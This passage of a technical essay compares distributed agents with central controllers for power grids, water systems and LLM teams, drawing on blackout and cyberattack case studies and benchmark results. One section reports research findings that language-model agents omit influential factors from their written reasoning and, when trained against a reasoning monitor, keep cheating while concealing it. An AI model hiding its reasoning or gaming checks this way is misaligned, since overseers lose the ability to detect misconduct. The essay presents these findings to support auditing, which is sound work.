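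The regional coordinator should have noticed the danger, but its state estimator was out of action for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had corrected a data problem and then forgotten to switch the automatic runs back on. It also had no joint procedure with the neighbouring region's coordinator for a problem that one of them saw in the other's area. Soon after 16:05, the failures spread beyond Ohio, and within minutes about 50 million people had lost power. Investigators then had to reconcile thousands of records from devices whose clocks disagreed, and the task force recommended recorders with synchronised clocks.

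The 2003 blackout supports a shared view of the grid more strongly than it supports a single controller. FirstEnergy's control room was central for its own area, yet its operators stopped receiving alarms when one program failed. Operators can't easily tell a failed alarm system from one with nothing to report, so every monitor should regularly signal to an independent system that it is working. A utility can also let local agents make decisions while a separate central archive records their data with synchronised timestamps.

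### Reasons that language models give

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning can omit factors that influenced the decision. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Anthropic in 2025, tested this by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. An agent that reviews outage requests could similarly approve one because it carries a manager's name, but give only technical reasons.

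The written reasoning can still expose misconduct. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a second model caught more cheating by a coding agent when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they trained the agent to avoid reasoning that the second model flagged, it kept cheating and learned not to mention it. A Google DeepMind team found the same year that models struggle to hide their intentions when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, so an operator should repeat the tests on the model it plans to use.

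Changing the input is more reliable. The inspector can remove the manager's name from the request, run the agent again and see whether the decision changes. The test needs more than one run, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

This variation also makes it harder to trace faults among several agents. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for systems in which one agent directs the others. The tool compares repeated runs of the same task by finding milestones that recur in them, such as obtaining a particular piece of data. A developer can then see where a failed run diverged from a successful one and open the original log at that point. Yan and colleagues evaluated the tool with a case study and expert interviews, which don't measure how many more faults it finds. The paper also describes tools that let developers pause agents at each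 step, or reset a message and continue from there.

Fully automatic tracing is less advanced. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* tested methods on logs of failed runs in 2025. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for finding the decisive step was right 14.2 per cent of the time. Yan and colleagues still considered developers indispensable in 2026. The auditing program that Laws and colleagues tested did much better, but it had cryptographic records and was looking for deliberate attacks. Repeated runs are also harder to arrange for physical equipment. An operator cannot repeat a blackout, so they need a simulator that can replay the logged data.

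### What an inspector should be able to obtain

The requirements are the same for both designs. A central operator can supply most of them from one place, while the owners of local agents would have to accept them as a condition of connecting to the network. An inspector should be able to obtain:

- the program version and settings that each agent or controller was using at any given time, and the name of whoever approved them
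- a contract for each agent or controller, including what it does when its assumptions fail
- every proof that the supplier relies on, with the exact condition, the range of inputs, the program version, and any checks that failed or ran out of time
- the measurements, messages, bids, orders and actions behind each decision, in enough detail to replay it
- time stamps from synchronised clocks, with their maximum error, which has to be much smaller for relays than for a five-minute market
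- a way to rerun a past decision with one input changed
- a record of the actions that monitors blocked, and evidence that the monitors were working the rest of the time
- a view of the whole network that marks missing or outdated data, and independent meter readings to check it against
- a simulator that runs the real control software for the whole group of agents or the central controller
- for language models, the complete instructions, the outputs, the calls to other programs and any written reasoning, with the reasoning treated as evidence to check

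## Keeping a failure from spreading

Inspection catches some faults before they do harm, but others will occur in service. A designer therefore has to limit how much of the network any single fault can disable.

Suppose a controller has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given month. If it runs 100 districts, its failure disables all of them. If each district has its own equally reliable agent, and the agents fail independently, the average loss is the same, but large losses become very rare and small ones much more common.

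| | One controller for 100 districts | 100 independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of districts lost per month | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Chance of losing at least three | 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Chance of losing all 100 | 0.1% | 1 in 10³⁰⁰ |

The 9.5 per cent is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰. Accepting more frequent small outages to make the loss of all 100 districts at once less likely is worthwhile when damage grows faster than the number of districts lost. This can happen because repair crews and mobile generators that could all go to one dark district would have to be divided among 100. If the damage equals the square of the number of districts lost, the average monthly damage is 10 with the single controller (0.001 × 100²) and only 0.11 with separate agents.

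Dividing control among separate agents is a bad choice when the system needs all its parts at once. If a pipeline has 100 pumping sections and stops whenever one of them stops, using a separate agent for each section instead of one central agent raises the monthly chance of a stoppage from 0.1 to 9.5 per cent.

Local agents may also be less reliable than a central controller, because a utility can afford trained staff and spare hardware at one control centre but not at 100 roadside cabinets. If each agent fails ten times as often, the average loss rises to one district a month, and the chance of losing at least one rises to 63 per cent.

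The weakest assumption is that districts fail independently. Agents that share code or settings can fail together, and one district's failure can cause another's. Suppose each failed district brings down 0.5 others on average. In a large network, one initial failure then leads to an average of two failed districts, including the first. At 0.9, the average is ten, and at 1 or more the failure can spread across the whole network.

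### Separate programs on connected equipment

Dividing control among separate programs doesn't stop a failure from spreading through the power lines, pipes or roads that connect the equipment. Hines and Talukdar (2007), in *Controlling cascading failures with cooperative autonomous agents*, give the example of the North American blackout of 9 November 1965. A relay with a faulty setting disconnected a line between Niagara and Toronto. The power shifted to three parallel lines and overloaded them, and the failure cascaded without any faulty message, cutting off 30 million customers.

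In *Multi-Agent Learning for Resilient Distributed Control Systems*, Zhao, Rieger and Zhu (2022) warn that a subsystem acting to limit the damage from an attack may make another perform worse. For example, a district that disconnects its generators to protect them leaves its neighbours to supply the missing power.

But there is often time to act. In a 1996 blackout in the western United States, lines stayed overloaded for 22 seconds before relays began disconnecting them in quick succession. Hines and Talukdar designed agents to act during such delays.

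### Agents that cut load to stop a cascade

Hines and Talukdar placed one agent at each node of a simulated grid. An agent could reduce only the load and generation at its own node. When it detected an overloaded line, it took these steps:

1. It built a model of the grid from constant measurements of nearby nodes and older, rougher data about nodes up to ten lines away. It assumed that everything beyond them was intact.
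2. It calculated the cheapest set of cuts, at its own node and others, that would remove the overload over four time steps.
3. It compared its plan with those of the agents that it expected to act. If the plans differed greatly, the agents exchanged data and calculated again, up to three times.
4. It carried out its own part of the first time step, measured the result and started again.

Each agent therefore solved a rough version of the whole problem and relied on the others to do their parts. The main tests used a standard grid model with 118 nodes. In each of 771 simulations, the grid lost two lines in a combination known to cause overloads. The researchers varied the reach of the constant measurements from one to six lines and ran every case with and without cooperation (step 3).

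In a typical case where measurements reached two lines away, cooperating agents removed the overload in four time steps, as planned, but agents acting alone didn't remove it in the time allowed. Hines and Talukdar report similar results on other test grids. Agents acting alone could miss an overload just outside the area they measured, while cooperating agents learned of it because a neighbour reported it to them. Hines and Talukdar concluded that agents without cooperation might need more communication than the technology of the time could provide.

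The simulation calculated the steady flows after each round of cuts but not the swings in between, so it doesn't show that the agents would work in a cascade that takes less than a second. Hines and Talukdar warn that the agents might make such a cascade worse, and suggest that agents monitor how quickly conditions are changing to judge whether they can respond successfully.

Equipping all 50,000 nodes of the eastern American grid would have cost about $68 million a year by their estimate. The agents would save $400 million a year if they halved the number of large cascades, but the halving is an assumption, not a result. The method also depends on operators honestly reporting the cost of cutting off customers, because an operator that overstates its costs can push the cuts onto its neighbours.

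### When an agent loses a link

These agents depended on their messages, so a designer has to decide what an agent should do when a link fails. In *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) looked for a general rule for an agent that can no longer observe another agent's actions. The agent can still calculate the value of each of its options for every action the other agent might take. The rule has to reduce those values to a single figure for each option, such as the best case, the worst case or the average.

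A small example shows how all three can fail. If the hidden agent is running, option A is worth 2 and option B is worth 1. If it is off, A is worth 0 and B is worth 3. B looks better in the best case (3 against 2), in the worst case (1 against 0) and on average (2 against 1). But if the hidden agent is running, A is the right choice.

Brown and colleagues prove that in some systems, losing this one link is disastrous under any reasonable rule, even though the hidden agent hardly affects the other's payoff. Such systems exist for any *ε* above zero, where *ε* is the largest change that the hidden agent can cause in that payoff, on a scale where the best state of the whole system scores 1. If *ε* is 0.01, for instance, the best state in which the agents can settle after the loss may score only a hundredth of the worst one in which they could settle before.

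This can happen even if every gain in an agent's own payoff raises the system's score by the same amount. The damage can build up in small steps. The agent without the link makes a slightly wrong choice, the others respond correctly to it, and their response leads the agent to another wrong choice.

Some conditions limit the harm:

- **Few possible actions.** Suppose the agents have *m* possible combinations of actions and usually choose the best option but occasionally try another. With any rule that stays within the range of possible payoffs, the score is then at least 1 − 8*εm*. If *ε* is 0.0001, five on/off switches guarantee a score of 0.97 and ten guarantee 0.18, but eleven guarantee nothing.
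- **The same gap for everyone.** Suppose all the agents share one objective, none of the others can observe the weakly connected agent, and they all assume the best case. The system then stays within *ε* of its best score. Losing more links can therefore do less harm than losing one, but Brown and colleagues want more research before anyone treats this as design advice.
- **Suitable substitute values.** If the system has only one stable state, it keeps that state as long as the agent's substitute values favour the options that are best for the whole system. The agent may lack the information to calculate them, so an engineer with a model of the whole system would have to do it in advance.

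The proof shows that bad cases exist but not that they are common, and it covers only agents that ignore past results. It does show that no single rule for these agents is safe whichever link is lost, so engineers have to test the links of their own system in a simulator. For a network with 200 links, testing the loss of each link takes 200 runs, and testing the loss of every pair takes another 19,900.

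### When some agents lie

A faulty agent can do more harm by sending false messages than by falling silent, especially if it tells different agents different things. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analysed it in 1982 through a story about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. If messages are unsigned, the honest agents can be sure of agreeing only if there are more than three times as many agents in total as faulty ones, so a system needs at least four agents to tolerate one faulty agent.

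Three agents can't reliably agree on an action if one of them sends false messages. If agent A orders agent B to open a breaker, but agent C reports that A said to keep it closed, B can't tell whether A gave conflicting orders or C misreported A's order. A fourth agent gives B another report, so B can follow the majority.

If A signs its orders, C can't misquote them, and the honest agents can agree on what to do no matter how many others lie. But if each agent contributes its own measurement, more than half of the agents still have to be honest. Messages must also arrive within a known time. If delays are unpredictable, there again have to be more than three times as many agents as liars, even with signatures.

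Language-model agents can also mislead one another through honest mistakes, which teams sometimes amplify. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the older methods to such agents. Each agent answers a question, receives its neighbours' answers and scores them all itself. It discards up to a fixed number of the worst answers that score below its own, then uses the rest to revise its answer. The network needs enough links to stay connected when agents ignore some of their neighbours.

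In the main test, three of the seven agents were unreliable. Two used weaker models, and the third was an adversary that claimed to be completely confident. The researchers compared the new method with an earlier one that relies on agents' self-reported confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, with all the agents linked to one another, the earlier method cut their average accuracy from 69 to 14 per cent, while the new method left it at 69.5 per cent. Across two sets of questions and three network layouts, the new method never changed the average by more than three points, so it prevented harm but did little to improve accuracy.

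Three unreliable agents among seven is more than the classical limit allows. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the method doesn't guarantee agreement and the agents could check the answers to the questions by reasoning. An agent on a grid can't check by reasoning whether a distant breaker has really opened. The method is also slow, with seven agents needing 49 calls to a language model for three rounds. It might help agents review a maintenance plan, but not respond to a short circuit.

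### Ukraine, 2015: attackers take over the control rooms

On 23 December 2015, attackers struck three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within half an hour of each other. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, they had probably stolen valid passwords beforehand. They opened breakers remotely, partly with the companies' own control software, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that the attack disconnected 30 substations for three hours at one company.

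The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They erased computers, disabled devices that linked substations to the control rooms, and scheduled the backup power supplies to switch off.

Central control failed here because whoever controlled a company's central system could open breakers across its whole territory. Crews restored the supply by going to the substations, switching them to manual and closing the breakers by hand. SANS, a security training organisation, says all service returned within three to six hours, but warns that utilities more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large areas this way. Dividing control among three companies gave little protection, because the same approach worked against all of them.

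### Amazon, 2025: redundant programs interfere with one another

Amazon's outage of October 2025 began with programs meant to make its cloud service more reliable. Other systems find its DynamoDB database through an address record, which lists the machines they can connect to. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program regularly produces a new plan for this record. Three copies of another program, each in a separate group of data centres, independently apply the plans.

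On the night of 19 October, one of the three copies was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it reached the main record, another copy applied a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one. The faster copy's routine clean-up then deleted outdated plans, including the one now in use. This left the record empty and prevented all three copies from fixing it, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

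Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but other problems lasted until the next afternoon. Servers already running continued to work, but the system that starts new servers had lost contact with many machines and tried to reconnect to them all. The attempts took so long that they expired and joined the queue again. This continued until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Automatic health checks then removed working equipment from service because new servers didn't yet have their network settings.

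Local control failed in this case because independent copies each followed their instructions but together produced a bad result. The failure spread widely because the copies all changed one central record that many other services depended on. The immediate remedy is for each copy to check that its plan is still current when it writes to the record, not only when it starts.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: generators disconnect as the voltage rises

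Both local and central control failed in the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. The cascade involved reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of causes rather than a single root cause.

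At 12:32:57, a fault-free transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later it lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and then 928 megawatts across several provinces. These generators had been absorbing reactive power, so their loss raised the voltage further and caused more disconnections. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

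Local equipment contributed to the failure. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output instead of responding to the voltage. Some conventional power stations didn't provide the voltage support that the rules required. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that protection systems at some plants disconnected them at voltages they should have withstood, sometimes without any delay.

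Central control was too slow to stop the voltage rise because operators had to switch shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 42 per cent of the reactors' capacity was disconnected when the final rise began, including some that operators had disconnected minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. Operators had also reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed oscillations in the grid but raised the voltage. Spain's rules made matters worse by allowing the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, the level at which some plants were free to disconnect.

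Automatic schemes disconnected customers as designed, but they were meant mainly to stop a fall in frequency and couldn't stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Cutting load can even raise the voltage, because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded. The expert panel recommends that generators respond to voltage and that reactors switch automatically. Both changes would assign fast control to local equipment whose settings are checked centrally.

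### Containing a failure and testing the containment

A fallback mode has to suit the device. A charger can stop when it loses contact, but a generator should usually keep running. In December 2025, an attack cut communications between grid operators and at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The farms kept generating electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's cybersecurity response team.

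Engineers can test a fallback mode by disconnecting an agent without warning, then by sending it frozen, late and false data. They need to include false data because a fallback that starts only when data stop arriving may never start if the data are wrong. Amazon's customer support site could bypass an internal system that failed to respond, but during the outage that system returned invalid responses instead, and the site locked out legitimate users. Engineers should also disconnect many agents at once in a simulator, because 1,000 chargers that stop together cause a disturbance.

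Manual operation, the last fallback, depends on having enough people. If one crew needs an hour to restore a substation, ten crews can restore 30 substations in three hours but need 30 hours for 300. CISA advises operators to practise for a control system that is actively working against them, so an exercise that only simulates blank screens is not enough.

Islanding means separating part of a grid so that it can run on its own generators. It stops a failure from spreading through the lines, but the island also loses help from its neighbours. An island with 60 megawatts of load and 45 of generation has to disconnect 15 megawatts of load almost at once. After the Iberian blackout, several regions failed to restart from their own power stations and had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Power Magazine reports that the expert panel wants island operation and starting without outside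 power to be tested realistically every three years. Operators can begin these tests by separating a district when it is exchanging almost no power with the rest of the grid, then try harder conditions.

Limits on authority restrict how much equipment an agent can switch and how fast. Amazon is adding such a limit to its load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, so that a single load balancer can't remove too much capacity when health checks fail. A substation could block remote orders to open more than three breakers in ten minutes unless someone on site confirms them. This limit would have slowed the attackers in Ukraine, but it would also slow an operator who urgently needs to cut load.

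A run-time monitor should enforce the limit, so that an attacker who controls the agent can't remove it. Engineers can test this by giving a team the agent's passwords and asking them to exceed the limit. For agents built on language models, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends building such boundaries into the system instead of relying on written instructions. It also warns that shared memory makes the effects of an attack harder to undo.

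If groups of agents receive updates through separate channels, each channel needs its own server, signing keys and approver. Engineers can send a harmless test update through one channel, check that no agent on another channel receives it, and then practise withdrawing it. A private network doesn't guarantee separation. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes an attack on a second Polish heat and power plant that involved a private mobile-data connection.

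A central controller needs a standby at another site. If the standby takes over 99 times out of 100, the chance of losing all 100 districts in a month falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. With 100 local agents, the chance would be 1 in 20,000 if 5 per cent of each agent's failures came from a cause that disabled all the agents. A central controller with a good standby can therefore be less likely to lose every district than local agents that share a weakness.

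If the link between the main and standby control sites fails, both might start giving orders. A third site can prevent this by deciding which one is in charge. Operators should regularly run the network from the standby site for several days, including busy periods, and practise taking control away from a main site that is still running but sending wrong orders.

Engineers should also test the return to normal. Amazon's system became overloaded when it tried to reconnect to so many machines, and its engineers had no established procedure for this. Local agents that all reconnect after an outage could overload a coordinator in the same way, so they should reconnect in small groups, and the test should include the full number of agents.

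## Testing a distributed design against a central one

Disconnecting agents or switching to a standby site shows an operator only whether a design survives its own faults. To learn whether another design would do better, the operator has to run both on the same simulated network against the same disturbances. Published comparisons only partly meet this standard, and they come from simulators and laboratories, not from networks in service.

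### A fair contest

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) provides a suitable test bed for power grids. It is designed for controllers that learn by trial and error, and it uses a simulator from the French grid operator RTE. In earlier competitions on that simulator, each team chose its own input data and its own short list of permitted actions, so a good result didn't prove that the team's method was better. RL2Grid standardises the data, the actions and the scoring. Its simulated grids limit how much power lines can carry and how fast generators can change output, and a disconnected line can't be reconnected immediately. Some lines go out for planned maintenance and others fail without warning.

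Testers should compare the distributed design with a central controller that specialists have tuned for the same network, a hierarchical mixture of the two, and the control system already in place. Each design should get the same number of tuning runs and the same total computing power. If 100 local agents have one processor each, the central controller should have 100 processors, and both designs should have the same deadline.

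Data are harder to equalise between designs. If every design receives the same measurements, the test isolates the effect of dividing up the decisions. In service, however, a central controller might lack data on how full private batteries are, and a local agent might have no data on a line 50 kilometres away. The test is therefore worth running twice, once with equal data and once with the data each design would have in service.

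Both designs should also face identical disturbances, down to the minute. Suppose the weather gives daily operating costs a standard deviation of about €10,000, and one design is €500 a day cheaper on average. If the designs run on different days, the tester needs about 3,200 days of each before the difference is twice its standard error. If they run on the same simulated days, and the daily difference between them has a standard deviation of only €1,000, 16 days are enough.

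| Measure | How to obtain it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Add up energy, wear, computing, maintenance and the harm to customers who lose supply | Leaving out the staff who look after hundreds of local devices |
| Limit violations | Record how many, how large and how long | Averaging over minutes, which conceals fast swings |
| Worst case | Search for the most damaging combination of faults | Taking the worst of a few random runs |
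| Recovery time | Measure until everything is back within limits and postponed demand has caught up | Stopping the clock before the rebound |
| Messages sent | Count them, and find the longest chain in which each message has to wait for the one before | Reporting only the total traffic |
| Time to find a fault | Plant a fault, give the logs to engineers who don't know about it, and time them | Using the engineers who built the system |

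The tester should report these measures separately, because the choice of weights in a combined score can decide the winner.

### How comparisons mislead

The usual trick is a weak opponent, such as a central controller with last year's settings. It works in the other direction too, when agents that can't exchange messages stand in for distributed control in general. Other problems are harder to notice:

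- The distributed design has a hidden centre. In the Olympic Peninsula trial, for example, one central computer cleared the market.
- One design has had more training, or the test stops at a point that happens to suit it.
- There are too few agents. A market can be stable with nine agents and oscillate with eleven, and in RAND's grid game a few AI-equipped operators helped while many did harm.
- Faults arrive one at a time, although a storm can take out a power line and a data link together.
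- Messages always arrive at once.

Dorsch, Kurtz and Wietfeld, in *Communications in Distributed Smart Grid Control*, tested the last two assumptions at TU Dortmund. They connected five computers through real network switches. Each computer ran the agent for one substation in a standard model of the New England grid. In their scenario the data links ran along the power lines, so the failure of one line also cut a link, just when the agents needed to exchange more data. On an ordinary network, the average message delay between two of the substations rose from about 350 microseconds to more than 10 seconds. On a network that gave the agents' messages priority, it rose only slightly.

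If each message takes 10 seconds to arrive, a negotiation with five rounds, and one message each way per round, would take 100 seconds. In the 1996 blackout, relays began to act after only 22 seconds. A simulation with instant messages would not have shown this problem.

This test compared two data networks, not distributed and central control. The overloaded links would also have impaired a central controller that relied on them. The better network was itself centrally managed, by a program that chose routes and priorities for all the messages. Dorsch and colleagues recommend running several copies of this program.

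In a later Dortmund thesis, *Coordination of Impedance Controllers and Flexible Power for Curative Congestion Management*, Pohl (2024) developed agents that relieve overloaded lines by shifting power onto other lines and by adjusting flexible generators and loads. Pohl compared the agents with an optimisation program in simulations, then ran them in a laboratory with real power-flow devices, communication delays and a control-room system, most of which earlier simulations had left out. A buyer can ask a supplier for both kinds of test.

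### Power grids: a divided result

*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) extended the RL2Grid test bed to several agents and compared them with a single controller that saw the whole grid. The controllers act every five simulated minutes. A run ends early if demand goes unmet or part of the grid is cut off, and the score is the share of the planned run completed.

In one task, three agents shared a grid with 14 substations. They could connect or disconnect lines and regroup the equipment inside a substation, which changes the path the power takes. In the other task, agents on a grid with 118 substations adjusted the output of generators and batteries. The table gives the average scores on two years of test data, with the best distributed method for each task.

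| Controller | Switching, 14 substations | Adjusting output, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Simple reconnection rule | not tested | 0.34 |
| Distributed agents | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Central controller | 0.38 | 0.67 |

Dividing the grid probably made the switching task easier to learn. The three agents had 61, 55 and 89 possible actions, while a single controller for all three areas would face almost 300,000 combinations. But the learning method mattered at least as much as the architecture. Another distributed method scored 0.04 on the same task, which is worse than taking no action.

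The result of the second task depended on how long training ran. The distributed agents were ahead after 3 million steps. The central controller later overtook them, but needed about 10 million steps to reach its final level.

Giving both designs the same help may not make the comparison fair either. One optional aid makes no changes to the grid unless a line is close to its limit. It greatly improved the single controllers in the earlier RL2Grid tests, but when several agents used it in the switching task, survival was only about 20 per cent. Marchesini and colleagues think it left the agents too few opportunities to practise acting together.

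The distributed agents also had some central help. During training, a shared program with information about the whole grid evaluated their actions. In the second task, the local agents controlled only renewable generators and batteries, while one agent adjusted the other generators across the grid. By the definitions used for the military camp, that is a mixture of distributed and central control.

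None of these controllers is close to being usable. A score of 0.79 means that, on average, the grid failed with about a fifth of the run left. The best distributed method kept the larger grid running for only a few steps when it used switching, a task at which a central controller had already failed in earlier work. The simulator also leaves out protection equipment and very fast changes. Because the central controller was also a learned policy, the results show which design is easier to train, but are weak evidence of how agents would compare with a well-tuned conventional optimiser.

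### Water and other fluids

The results for local agents are more encouraging in systems of pumps and valves. Normally, each pump maintains a set pressure and each valve regulates its own flow, without regard to the rest of the system. This is reliable but wastes energy, because a pump may push hard against half-closed valves.

In *Comparing Approaches to Distributed Control of Fluid Systems*, Logan, Stürmer and colleagues (2022) tried three kinds of agent on a generic fluid system. The first planned ahead with a model of the equipment, the second learned by trial and error, and the third traded in a market. The researchers expected the agents to use less energy than ordinary local control but more than central optimal control.

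Other testers could copy these two reference points, because they show how much of the possible saving a design achieves:

share achieved = (local − distributed) ÷ (local − central)

If local control uses 100 kilowatt-hours, central control 80 and the agents 83, the agents achieve 17 of the possible 20 kilowatt-hours of savings, or 85 per cent. Without the figure for central control, a supplier could advertise a 17 per cent saving and buyers would be unable to judge whether that was good.

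All three kinds of agent delivered the required flow, used less energy than conventional control and came close to the central optimum, although there was a trade-off between hitting the exact flow and saving energy. Extra modelling effort improved performance only slightly, which matters when plants are all built differently and a detailed model of each one costs too much. Sharing too much information was a disadvantage because it made the agents too dependent on one another.

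The market agents were more sensitive to disruptions than the agents that planned with a model or the learning agents with a limited view. An operator who expects unreliable links therefore has a reason to consider alternatives to auctions. However, the study used one generic system, and its results may not apply to a city's water network, which has reservoirs, long pipes and far more valves.

### Teams of language models

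*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most carefully matched comparison for language-model agents. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements on six sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget.

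The researchers' single agent is equivalent to a central controller. Their "centralised" design is closer to hierarchical control, because a coordinator divides the work among other agents and checks the results. Their independent agents exchange no messages, and a final program joins their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Error amplification |
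|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peer-to-peer agents | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus peer messages | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues used records of the agents' work to estimate the last column, which measures how much extra work resulted from mistakes that passed between agents or went uncorrected. The figure of 17 for independent agents does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The researchers put the increase in failed tasks at a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. By the averages in the table, independent agents failed 63 per cent of tasks and a single agent 53 per cent, a ratio of 1.18, while peer-to-peer agents failed slightly fewer than the single agent. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between the arrangements,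 amplification had no clear effect of its own on success.

The type of task made far more difference. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9 per cent of the time, and a coordinator with several agents raised that to 63.1 per cent. One agent could read official filings while another followed the news. In a planning task from the game Minecraft, independent agents cut the success rate from a single agent's 56.8 per cent to 17.0 per cent, and every other type of team also did worse than the single agent. Each step depended on the one before, so dividing the work only created more messages. On the grid, reviewing a batch of outage requests resembles the financial task, and preparing a restart after a blackout resembles the Minecraft task.

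The best-supported finding is that extra agents stopped helping once one agent could complete about 45 per cent of the tasks alone. This suggests that a utility could test a single agent before paying for a team.

None of the six sets of tasks involved controlling infrastructure. Two sets had only 20 tasks each, so their individual results could be off by about 20 percentage points. Newer models have replaced all nine models tested. If the newer models complete more tasks alone, there may be less to gain from teams, but the 45 per cent threshold may also have changed.

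### What gets lost between layers

Another drawback of a hierarchy of language models is that each layer leaves things out when it summarises the work of the layer below. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models this loss. In its model, an agent that receives *b* findings keeps each one with probability *C* ÷ *b*^*δ*, so a single agent with *N* findings keeps *C* × *N*^(1 − *δ*) of them on average.

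Arranging the agents in *k* layers gives each agent fewer findings to read, but every finding has to survive *k* summaries. The two effects of crowding cancel exactly, and only the repeated factor *C* remains. There is also a chance *μ* that an agent understands the instructions it receives from the layer above, so the number that reach the top is

*C*^*k* × *μ*^(*k* − 1) × *N*^(1 − *δ*)

Records of research agents and multi-agent tests gave about 0.34 for *δ*, 0.57 for *C* and 0.94 for *μ*. Each extra layer therefore keeps about 54 per cent of what would otherwise arrive. By the formula, about 12 of 100 findings arrive with a single agent and about 6 with two layers.

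Layers protect the agent at the top from errors. If 2 per cent of the items it reads are wrong, an agent that reads 100 findings has a 13 per cent chance of reading no errors. If it reads ten summaries instead, the chance is 82 per cent. With both effects included, the best number of layers in the model is two or three for realistic tasks, and no more than four even for a million findings.

These figures probably exaggerate both effects. The model counts a finding as lost even if the agent had no use for it, and it treats a single wrong item as a complete failure. It also assumes that a summary is no more likely to be wrong than one finding. The main records came from web research, where an agent can ignore most of what it finds, but in a control room a summary must not leave out an alarm. Measurements and alarms should reach the top in a fixed format, and language models should summarise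 only the background.

### Admission to service in stages

Even a fair simulation leaves out things that nobody thought to model. Marchesini and colleagues suggest offline simulation, running alongside the existing system, and safety filters before wider use. An operator could turn this into five stages, each with written conditions for moving to the next:

1. Replay. The new system receives the data from past storms, equipment failures and near misses. Since its actions would have changed what happened next, the recording has to feed a simulator that can respond.
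2. Shadow running. The system receives live data and decides what it would do, but its orders go only to a log.
3. Advice only. Operators see the recommendations and decide. They record why they rejected any, including those that turned out to be right.
4. Limited authority. The system acts alone on a few devices, within narrow limits that a separate monitor enforces.
5. Wider authority. The operator adds devices in groups and repeats the earlier tests as the number grows.

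The first three stages suit a central controller better. In shadow running, local agents can exchange bids, but the grid never responds to them, so the test can't reveal the oscillations that start when many devices react to one another. The advice stage is also awkward, because a person can consider one list of recommendations but not separate suggestions from 1,000 chargers. A program that combines them into one list would help, but it has to be tested too.

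Trials with limited authority suit local agents better than a central controller, since an operator can give an agent control of a single feeder and lose little if the agent fails. A central controller can also start with one district, but its main advantage is that it takes the whole network into account, and a trial in one district hardly tests that.

Each stage should last until enough relevant events have occurred, rather than for a fixed period. If a system makes 3,000 decisions without a mistake, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that it errs less than once in 1,000 decisions, provided that future conditions resemble those in the trial. At one decision every five minutes, 3,000 decisions take ten and a half days. Observing 3,000 cases of an emergency that happens ten times a year would take 300 years, so most of the evidence about emergencies has to come from replay and simulation.

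The operator should also write down the conditions for withdrawing the system before giving it any authority, when nobody yet has a reason to defend it. Reasonable conditions include an action that pushed equipment past a limit, a sudden rise in actions blocked by the monitor, an action that engineers can't explain within a week, and the loss of data the system relies on. A software update should send the system back at least one stage. The person on duty must be able to withdraw the system without asking for permission. If there are many local agents, the operator should withdraw them in groups to avoid a sudden jump in load.

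Operators can withdraw the new system only if the old controls stay installed and staff keep practising with them. Doing both reduces the savings that the new system was supposed to bring.

### Rules and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. The systems must also meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

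Under the Act as adopted, these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. A supplier should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies.

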